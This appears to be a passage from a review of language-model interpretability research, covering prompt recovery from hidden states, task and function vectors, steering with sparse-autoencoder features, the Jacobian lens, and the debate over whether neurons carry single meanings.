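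Both methods solve an easier problem than recovering a prompt from one state. At each position they already have the earlier tokens, and the state they match still includes the embedding of the token to be recovered. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) used only the last-token state. It trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert that state into a few embeddings, which a second language model used to write out the text.

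For new passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered roughly half of the tokens. The word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B at each model's best layer. The method recovered the topic better, with scores from 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1. With longer passages, token recovery declined, but the method still recovered meaning relatively well. Grammatical structure was easiest to recover from early to middle layers, and meaning from middle to late ones.

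Recovering half the tokens sets a lower bound on what the state contains, because a better decoder might recover more. A language model can guess some words from the topic, although the researchers report that recovery depended mainly on the state.

### Close together but still distinct

Exact recovery seems to contradict the evidence that late states group by task or output and carry less information about the current token. It doesn't, because injectivity only requires states to differ, by however little. Consider three prompts in the three-token vocabulary used earlier, where a state (u, v) gives "cold", "harsh" and "small" the logits u, v and −u − v:

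| Prompt | State | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The opposite of hot is" | (3.000, −1) | cold, 97.556% |
| "An antonym for hot is" | (3.001, −1) | cold, 97.559% |
| "The opposite of big is" | (−2, −2) | small, 99.5% |

The two prompts about "hot" have states 0.001 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.999999995. Both are about 5.1 from the state for "big", even though "The opposite of hot is" shares more words with the "big" prompt than with the other "hot" prompt. By distance, these states group by output rather than by tokens.

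Someone who knows the model can still tell the wordings apart by computing the state for each and checking which one matches. A linear probe can also tell them apart. If it subtracts 3.0005 from the first coordinate and multiplies the result by 10,000, the scores are −5 and 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3% for "antonym". The probe needs a very large weight because the difference between the states is so small.

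Small differences are also easily lost. Rounding each coordinate to two decimals would make the two states identical, and rounding to 4 bits can cause collisions in the same way. SIPIT's guarantee holds under noise only if the noise is less than half the distance between the closest candidates, here 0.0005.

This also explains how Voita and colleagues found a loss of information in a network that, by the theorem, loses none. They measured the information in a state's cluster label. K-means would put both "hot" prompts in one cluster, so their wording couldn't be recovered from the label, although it could still be recovered from the exact state. Only the information visible at the scale of the clusters declined with depth.

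Injectivity is therefore not evidence for or against any of the four groupings. The theorem holds before and after training, so it would apply equally to a network that grouped inputs only by tokens and to one that grouped them only by output, as long as no two inputs in a group had identical states.

The theorem does change what a successful probe can tell us. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a state that preserves its whole input. By the theorem, a last-token state preserves the whole prompt, so in principle it contains every property that the prompt determines. The useful evidence is how simple a successful probe can be, how few examples it needs, and whether it works on new wordings. None of these shows whether a later layer amplifies a difference as small as 0.001 or makes no use of it.

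## Moving and steering task states

To test whether a state determines which task a model performs, which probes can't show, researchers patch the state into a run on another prompt and look at the answer. Most of these experiments use in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and a new input, called the query, but no instruction. For example, given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the model has to infer that it should give the opposite of "big".

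### Extracting and inserting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector and its later layers apply that vector to the query. To test this, they needed a vector that didn't depend on the query and later layers that couldn't see the examples. Their procedure has four steps:

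1. Write a prompt with examples of a task and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, such as "Corn →".
4. At layer L, replace the state at that arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

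If the vector carries the task and not a finished answer, the model should answer "Yellow" instead of giving the color of a plum.

The researchers tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose L on separate data, and the best choice was a similar intermediate layer in every model. On average, the procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt, while the bare query reached only 10–20%. Individual tasks varied a lot, as these accuracies for LLaMA-13B show:

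| Task | Query only | Query and task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is weak evidence, since the model mostly repeats the first item without any help.

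In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt and the vector came from a different task with the same kind of input. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The model also followed the vector's task in 77% of cases when the two tasks were to capitalize a letter and to give the next letter, and in 78% when they were to give the first and the last item of a list. The type of input can't explain these results, because it was the same for both tasks in each pair.

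Hendel and colleagues also made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA-7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and a t-SNE plot showed one cluster per task. The current token was always the arrow, so it can't account for the clusters, but the words in the examples might. All the French-to-English vectors come from prompts full of French words, and all the capital-city vectors come from prompts full of place names.

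### Building a function vector from attention heads

In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reported a closely related result in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the last-token states of many antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce antonyms for 24.3% of bare queries. To get a stronger vector, they then looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last token.

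For each head, they first averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot → down, up → cold", which no longer demonstrate the task. During this run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

effect of a head = p(correct, head's output replaced) − p(correct, nothing replaced)

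They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the largest values, which in GPT-J were 10 out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

function vector = Σ (average output of head a on the task's prompts), over the selected heads a

The same attention heads are used for all the tasks, and only their outputs differ. They are mostly in early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The researchers add the vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through the network, whereas Hendel and colleagues replace the whole state.

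The table gives average percent accuracy on six tasks. It includes only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so the figures measure how much of this ability the vector restores.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

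Function vectors also worked in prompts very different from those they were extracted from. GPT-J rarely produced an antonym after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", but did so 67.7% of the time when the antonym vector was added. The vector worked in 52.7% of cases even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which prompts for a synonym. Across 20 other layouts for the examples and queries, average accuracy without examples rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, but it varied widely between layouts.

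### Task or type of output?

A vector for "country to capital" could work by making names of capitals more likely, with the query determining which one the model outputs. That would be closer to grouping by output than by task. Some vectors do contain information about likely outputs. When Todd and colleagues decoded the vectors with the unembedding, the one for plurals gave plural nouns, and the one for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector instead gave words related to reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the English-to-French vector gave nonsense.

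The researchers then built new vectors that produced the same scores as the originals through the unembedding, and tested them as function vectors. For antonyms, the original vector reached 48.2% accuracy. A vector that matched its scores for the top 100 tokens reached 4.8%, and one that matched its scores for the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%.

Some recovery is expected in that case because, as with final states, equal predictions generally require equal vectors, so the failures are more informative. For capitals, the rebuilt vector's distribution was almost the same as the original's (a KL divergence of 0.0019), but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 29.0%. A vector's effect in the middle of the network therefore depends on components that barely show in the output scores. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) makes the related argument that function vectors operate beyond what the logit lens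 can read.

The effect of adding a vector also drops sharply in late layers. If the vector only raised the scores of certain words, it should still work there. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computations in the layers that follow.

Vectors for different tasks can sometimes be combined. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. The researchers built a vector for the capital of the last country by arithmetic:

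last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

In GPT-J, this vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt and 15% for a function vector extracted in the usual way. The same sum for translating the last item into French reached only 6%. So the choice of item and the operation on it behave like separate parts of the vector for some tasks but not others.

### What a successful transfer proves

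A successful transfer shows that the inserted state, together with the rest of the network, is enough to make the model perform the task. Since the answer fits the new query, the state can't have worked merely by carrying the old answer. This agrees with the cross-language patching experiments, in which a state could carry the output language separately from the concept.

A transfer can succeed even if the states group by wording, because replacing a state moves everything in it, including traces of the dummy query that later layers may ignore and components as small as the task coordinate in the earlier probe example. A successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the task accounts for most of the distance between states.

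Function vectors are even weaker evidence about distances between states, because averaging increases the share of the result that comes from what the prompts have in common. Suppose each prompt's state is the sum of a task part with a squared length of 1 and an unrelated, prompt-specific part with a squared length of 99. The task then accounts for about 1% of the variance. Averaging 100 prompts for one task leaves the task part unchanged but reduces the squared length of the prompt-specific part to about 1. The task part now makes up about half of the average's squared length, so the average could work well as a function vector even though a single state's nearest neighbors would often belong to other tasks.

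*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks, the task vectors that formed naturally were often weak and mixed with information about the query. The researchers had to add a separate training objective to get strong vectors that didn't depend on the query.

### How the examples add up

Later studies examined how a model makes one vector out of several examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a function vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many. They then blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one example, which gave them a separate vector v for each example. A weighted sum came close to the full vector:

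function vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on an example's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. The fit also beat a null model, and inserting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect. These checks matter because a high cosine similarity could come from a component that all the vectors share, including one related to the query.

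An example's contribution depends on how clearly it identifies the task. In a prompt for turning verbs into the past tense, "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it also fits the task of copying the input, while "go → went" is clear. The researchers built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In one set of past-tense prompts with ten examples, the three clear ones received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples, about an even share, when the examples couldn't attend to one another. With normal attention, their share rose to 61%.

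An attention head matches a query vector against key vectors to select positions in the input, then passes on the value vectors from those positions. Wang and colleagues let information from other examples affect these two steps separately. Changing the matching improved the function vector more consistently than changing the values, which sometimes made it worse.

They also replaced either the examples or the query when computing the last token's query vector. Replacing the examples did more damage for most ambiguous tasks, but capitalization was affected more by replacing the query. A function vector can therefore depend on the query as well as the examples, so it may not be a pure representation of the task.

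### Mappings that one vector can't express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, also describe a task vector as a weighted combination of the examples, but they add that the result acts like a single blended example. Their argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, trained on problems of the form y = Wx, where the model has to infer the matrix W from the examples. Given one example with input a and output b, the best single-layer version of this model estimates W, up to a constant, as

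W = b aᵀ, which gives the prediction Wx = b (a · x)

Every prediction is a multiple of b, so W has rank one. A rank-one matrix can't represent most mappings that run in both directions. If y = Wx and x = Wy, both x and y are multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1, which means W can only copy x or negate it.

The researchers mixed each task with its reverse to see whether language models have the same limit. For example, the right answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". The table gives LLaMA-7B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and with a task vector.

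| Mapping | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase / uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present / "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular / plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English / French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

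With the uppercase vector, the model usually produced the right letter in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as the theory predicts if an antonym is the negative of its word.

A simpler explanation for antonyms is that "give the opposite" is the same rule in both directions, so the vector doesn't have to make the model treat some inputs differently from others. A real language model also has nonlinear layers that could apply such a rule without a rank-one matrix. The experiment shows that single vectors failed on these mixed tasks, but doesn't establish that the linear model correctly explains why.

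*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) also shows limits of the vectors. It tests whether a model can apply a task to new combinations of words, using two tasks on sentences from reviews. The first is to find the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", and the second is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The model had to show the scope by extracting it, putting brackets around it or giving its last word.

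With the vectors, accuracy at finding the negation word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, but accuracy at finding the scope ranged from 0 to 50%. As in Todd and colleagues' work, these figures cover only sentences that the model got right with ten examples, so a general inability to do the task can't explain the gap. The gap might instead come from answer length, because most scope answers have several tokens.

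The success with negation words is also limited evidence of systematic understanding. With ten examples in the prompt, the models found the word in 62.0% and 64.3% of sentences, no better than the study's simple baseline (64.7%), so the vector may transfer a shortcut.

Replacing the whole state tended to work better than adding a function vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacement can overwrite what earlier layers have already computed, whereas addition leaves it in place. So if adding a vector fails, that does not prove that the source state did not encode the task.

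### Readable at most tokens, transferable at few

All these studies take the task state from the end of the prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared it with states at earlier positions. Each example in their prompts had a question line and an answer line, as in "Q: true" and "A: false". The letters Q and A, the colons and the line breaks were the same for every task, so they could compare states at identical tokens. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

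Once the model had seen at least one full example, linear probes at each of these tokens identified almost perfectly which of 14 tasks a prompt contained. A distinctive vocabulary makes some tasks easier to identify, but accuracy also stayed high for nine tasks that used the same vocabulary for different operations on word lists, such as choosing the first word or reversing the order.

The researchers then moved the state at each token to the same token in a prompt without examples. The state at the colon just before the answer restored the task. For most tasks, states from the other tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe could identify the task from them. The task vector seems to form just before each answer and disappear in between.

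A transfer in this test could also fail because of where the state was inserted. A state inserted at "Q" can affect the answer only if later tokens pick it up through attention. The researchers also moved states from other tokens to the final colon, where the state directly determines the answer. In this test, the state from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks. Li and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of task information as partly overlapping.

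The researchers measured the overlap in the 27-billion-parameter model. Classifiers trained to identify tasks at the other tokens also worked at the final colon. Their accuracy was 75% for tasks that involved rearranging or selecting several words from a list, and 100% for the other tasks. When they kept only the 20 main directions of variation in the final-colon states, the researchers found that accuracy fell to 35% for the list tasks but hardly changed for the others.

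For simple tasks like antonyms and capitals, which differ in vocabulary as well as operation, task identity lies in the directions that account for most of the distance between states. For list tasks with a shared vocabulary, much of it lies in directions that contribute little to that distance. The simple tasks may therefore appear to group by task in large part because their words differ. However, the list tasks are also harder to transfer, so vocabulary isn't the only difference between the two sets.

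Some tasks have no single state that transfers them well. In the Gemma models, for example, this was true of counting the colors or fruits in a three-word list. More examples in the prompt made the models much better at counting, but even after 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suggest that such tasks require the model to track intermediate results, which may be spread over several tokens or layers.

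A vector can also encode only part of a longer task. One task combined an antonym, a capital and a translation, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the final colon produced the first answer but not the others. The states for the later steps formed at the commas between answers. Moving a comma state to the matching comma in a prompt without examples restored the next answer in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model.

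The final-colon states for "antonym" also formed separate clusters depending on whether the prompt asked for one antonym, three antonyms or a mixed series of tasks that began with an antonym, even though the next operation was the same in each case. The clusters might reflect the words in the rest of the prompt or preparation for later steps.

### Instructions and examples

Internal states seem to depend on how a prompt presents a task as well as on the task itself. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from prompts that described a task in words, such as asking for an antonym, and from prompts that demonstrated it with examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads contributed to both vectors, but others mattered only for instructions or only for examples. Applying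 the two vectors together had benefits that neither provided alone.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples produce different, partly overlapping mechanisms rather than one common task representation. Studies that use only examples, including most of those above, may therefore find clusters specific to that form of prompt. Researchers would still need to compare whole states to learn whether an antonym instruction lies closer to antonym examples or to instructions for other tasks.

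### Small changes and sudden boundaries

Transfer experiments replace or shift a state in one large step. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one state to another gradually. They took the last-token states A and B from two prompts after the first layer and inserted points on the line between them into the run on the first prompt:

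inserted state = A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

At 50 values of α, they measured how far the final-layer state had moved from its original position. If the output depended smoothly on distance, it would change at a steady rate.

For some pairs, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. For pairs they considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear, which they take as a sign that both states lie in the same region.

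Suppose A and B are 10 units apart and the jump happens between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. The states at α = 0 and α = 0.4 are 4 units apart but give nearly the same output, while the states at α = 0.4 and α = 0.6 are only 2 units apart but give different outputs. Clustering by distance would group the second pair before the first, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to predict the model's output.

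In 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jumps were sharper in larger models and as training progressed. Models with random weights showed almost no sign of the jumps, so the regions come from training. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues say that the regions match differences in meaning, but their examples fit grouping by output at least as well. In one of the three pairs they classed as dissimilar, one text ends in "to call her" and the other in "to call him". These phrases mean nearly the same thing, but the most likely next token is "mom" after the first and a period after the second. The output jumped for this pair too. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three pairs of each kind, all chosen by hand.

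The early layer also limits the conclusion. After one layer, the last-token state still mostly represents the final word and its nearby context, and the other positions keep the states of the first prompt. The boundaries may therefore separate final words that lead to different predictions in that context, rather than whole prompts. The researchers mention preliminary signs that later layers behave the same way but don't report those results.

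### The request at one position, the reply at another

Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) uses these cases to test whether a model's internal states group by input or by output. The state for an answered harmful request should be closer to those for refused harmful requests if states group mainly by the nature of the request, and closer to those for answered harmless requests if they group mainly by the coming reply.

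States grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and mainly by whether the model was about to refuse at a token between the request and the reply. The paper notes that such clusters are likely to be fuzzy and to overlap.

Both states come from the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the change. The labels are still broad, because harmful requests may share vocabulary as well as a kind of meaning, and refusals often begin with the same few words. The later grouping could therefore reflect the decision to refuse or just the next token. Even so, these prompts appear to group by input at the first position and by output at the second, so a researcher who read only one position would reach a conclusion that depends on which one they chose.

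## Neurons, features and circuits sorted by their effect on the output

A hidden state is a sum of many contributions, and researchers can also study these one at a time. The simplest case is a neuron in an MLP. It computes a single number from the hidden state h, its activation a, and adds a fixed vector w multiplied by that number to the residual stream:

MLP output = a₁(h) w₁ + a₂(h) w₂ + … + aₙ(h) wₙ

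Researchers can describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by how its vector affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example where the two descriptions disagree. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron's one effect on the output is to promote the word "John" (the tool's name is John the Ripper). An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

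### Features that detect and features that promote

The features of a sparse autoencoder also have two sides. One part of the autoencoder determines when a feature is active, and another holds the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each side separately. They first applied the logit lens to the feature's direction and listed its top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model then ranked highest:

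output score = (1 − r/V) p with the feature amplified − (1 − r/V) p without it

Here p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary.

The researchers sampled 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round. Few features scored high on both. These three show what amplification does:

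| Layer | Top token | Input score | Output score | Text with the feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" |
| 22 | "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | Describes a girl's messy hair |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |

The "primary" feature affects the output, but in the same way the word "primary" would if it appeared in the prompt. The "contact" feature works similarly, even though its output score is fairly high.

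Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but they may still be important, because both scores depend on a fixed list of tokens. A feature for "give the antonym" would respond to many different words and promote many different answers, so it could score near zero on both. In the middle layers, translations clustered by meaning and grid puzzles by action, so the scores may miss the features that matter most for those groupings.

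Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in the generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether the feature promotes those tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better test because it scores whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The results below are for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

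| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain the rest of the improvement. A later study, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also finds that the features whose activations correlate best with a behavior are not the best set for steering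 it.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were already a final state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the later layers into account. They calculate how a tiny change to the state at one position would change the final-layer states at that position and every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is the Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer:

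J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over positions t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's final normalization step. If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, a middle-layer state of (0, 2) gives "cold", "harsh" and "small" logits of 0, 2 and −2, so the logit lens's top token is "harsh". If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, then J h = (2, 0), and the Jacobian lens's top token is "cold" (ignoring normalization). Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens picks out words that a state tends to make the model produce at some point, not necessarily next.

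In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". The top token was "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it was "edly", the token that came next in the sentence.

In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the state's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

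Gurnee and colleagues describe these middle-layer directions as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". "Nine" fits that description because it is an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence. But the lens always returns vocabulary words, selected by their effect on later text. It can detect a direction for the format of a prompt, for example, only if that direction also makes the model more likely to name the format. The experiments therefore support splitting "output" into the next token and the things a model could say later in a suitable context. They are weaker evidence that the directions are independent of output.

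Some of the results look more like grouping by meaning or by task. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that once "France" is active in these directions, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The "France" component stays the same while the task and the answer change. The task can also change what the lens shows for identical text. The researchers put a question before the same passage, asking either for the next word or for its part of speech. When the question asked for the part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. When it asked for the next word, they appeared nowhere, although the model still answered with an adjective ("unacceptable"). A property can therefore influence the output without appearing in the lens.

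Distances between hidden states would show very little of this. A small number of lens directions can reproduce at most 10% of a state's variance. For vectors that represent a single concept, the median is 6–7%. When the researchers split such vectors into this part and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size, swapping the lens part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder worked in 5%. So two prompts that both have "nine" active needn't have hidden states that are close together, and the lens can't be used to determine which property accounts for most of the distance.

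The method is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Do neurons have one function each?

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron's vector is fixed, so the neuron can only add more or less of it, or subtract it when the activation is negative (as the "John" neuron does). Unrelated inputs can therefore have the same effect.

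The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers to check whether a vector means the same thing elsewhere in the network. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is slightly at odds with the reason for using a Jacobian lens, which is that representations change between layers, though the early layers, where the logit lens does worst, may be among the exceptions. The researchers also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

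A model's hidden states can be hard to read even if its neurons are readable. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, which is called superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like this happens in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This is partly because the residual stream needs much more compression, and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, the distance between two hidden states mixes many overlapping features, while comparing which neurons fired would keep them separate. Linsefors's case is an argument rather than a measurement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many units it takes to describe a model's computations,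 and found that it takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire makes a broader case for neurons, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that apparent mixtures arise mostly because a neuron adds related functions one at a time during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that is typical, the same neuron can group inputs by tokens early in training and partly by meaning later.

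In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". Some of the exceptions also disappear when one considers the output. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool had looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

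In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure isn't comparable with the 90% figure. It is fairer to compare results for the same model, and Cammarata now puts the figure for GPT-2 XL at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Most of the increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore comes from new tools and criteria rather than newer models.

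Critics dispute the criteria. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The growth explanation makes the dispute harder to resolve, because one can link almost any two inputs by a chain of small steps chosen afterwards.

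Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, names three findings that would count against the view:

- Individual neurons rarely have an identifiable role, so that the meaningful units are groups of neurons or directions.
- Neurons take extreme values on a range of inputs too varied for any short description.
- Descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

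The researchers tested all three in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had either a single role or one that was by far the most important. Another model could use the written descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related topic. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

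Two other findings would count against Cammarata's explanation in particular. One is a neuron that acquires an unrelated function during training with no intermediate step. The other is a circuit that spreads a concept over unrelated neurons and then recovers it in later neurons. Cammarata says the best-known example of such a circuit, in an image model, was a misreading, and that he knows of no other.

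### Which tasks share neurons

If neurons are meaningful units, researchers can compare tasks by the neurons they depend on. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced its activation on the original prompt with its activation on the alternative:

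score = (a_alternative − a_original) × ∂(logit difference between the two answers) / ∂a

A neuron that responds equally to both prompts scores zero, so a neuron won't be listed just for responding to wording that the prompts share.

The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons. Random lists of this length would have an overlap of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

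Han and colleagues then replaced the top neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might be responding to topic. The researchers give two reasons to doubt this. The overlap carried information beyond how similar the prompts were in meaning. Also, GPT-2, which represents word meanings but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. The GPT-2 comparison is weaker evidence, because scores based on answers the model can't get right may be mostly noise.

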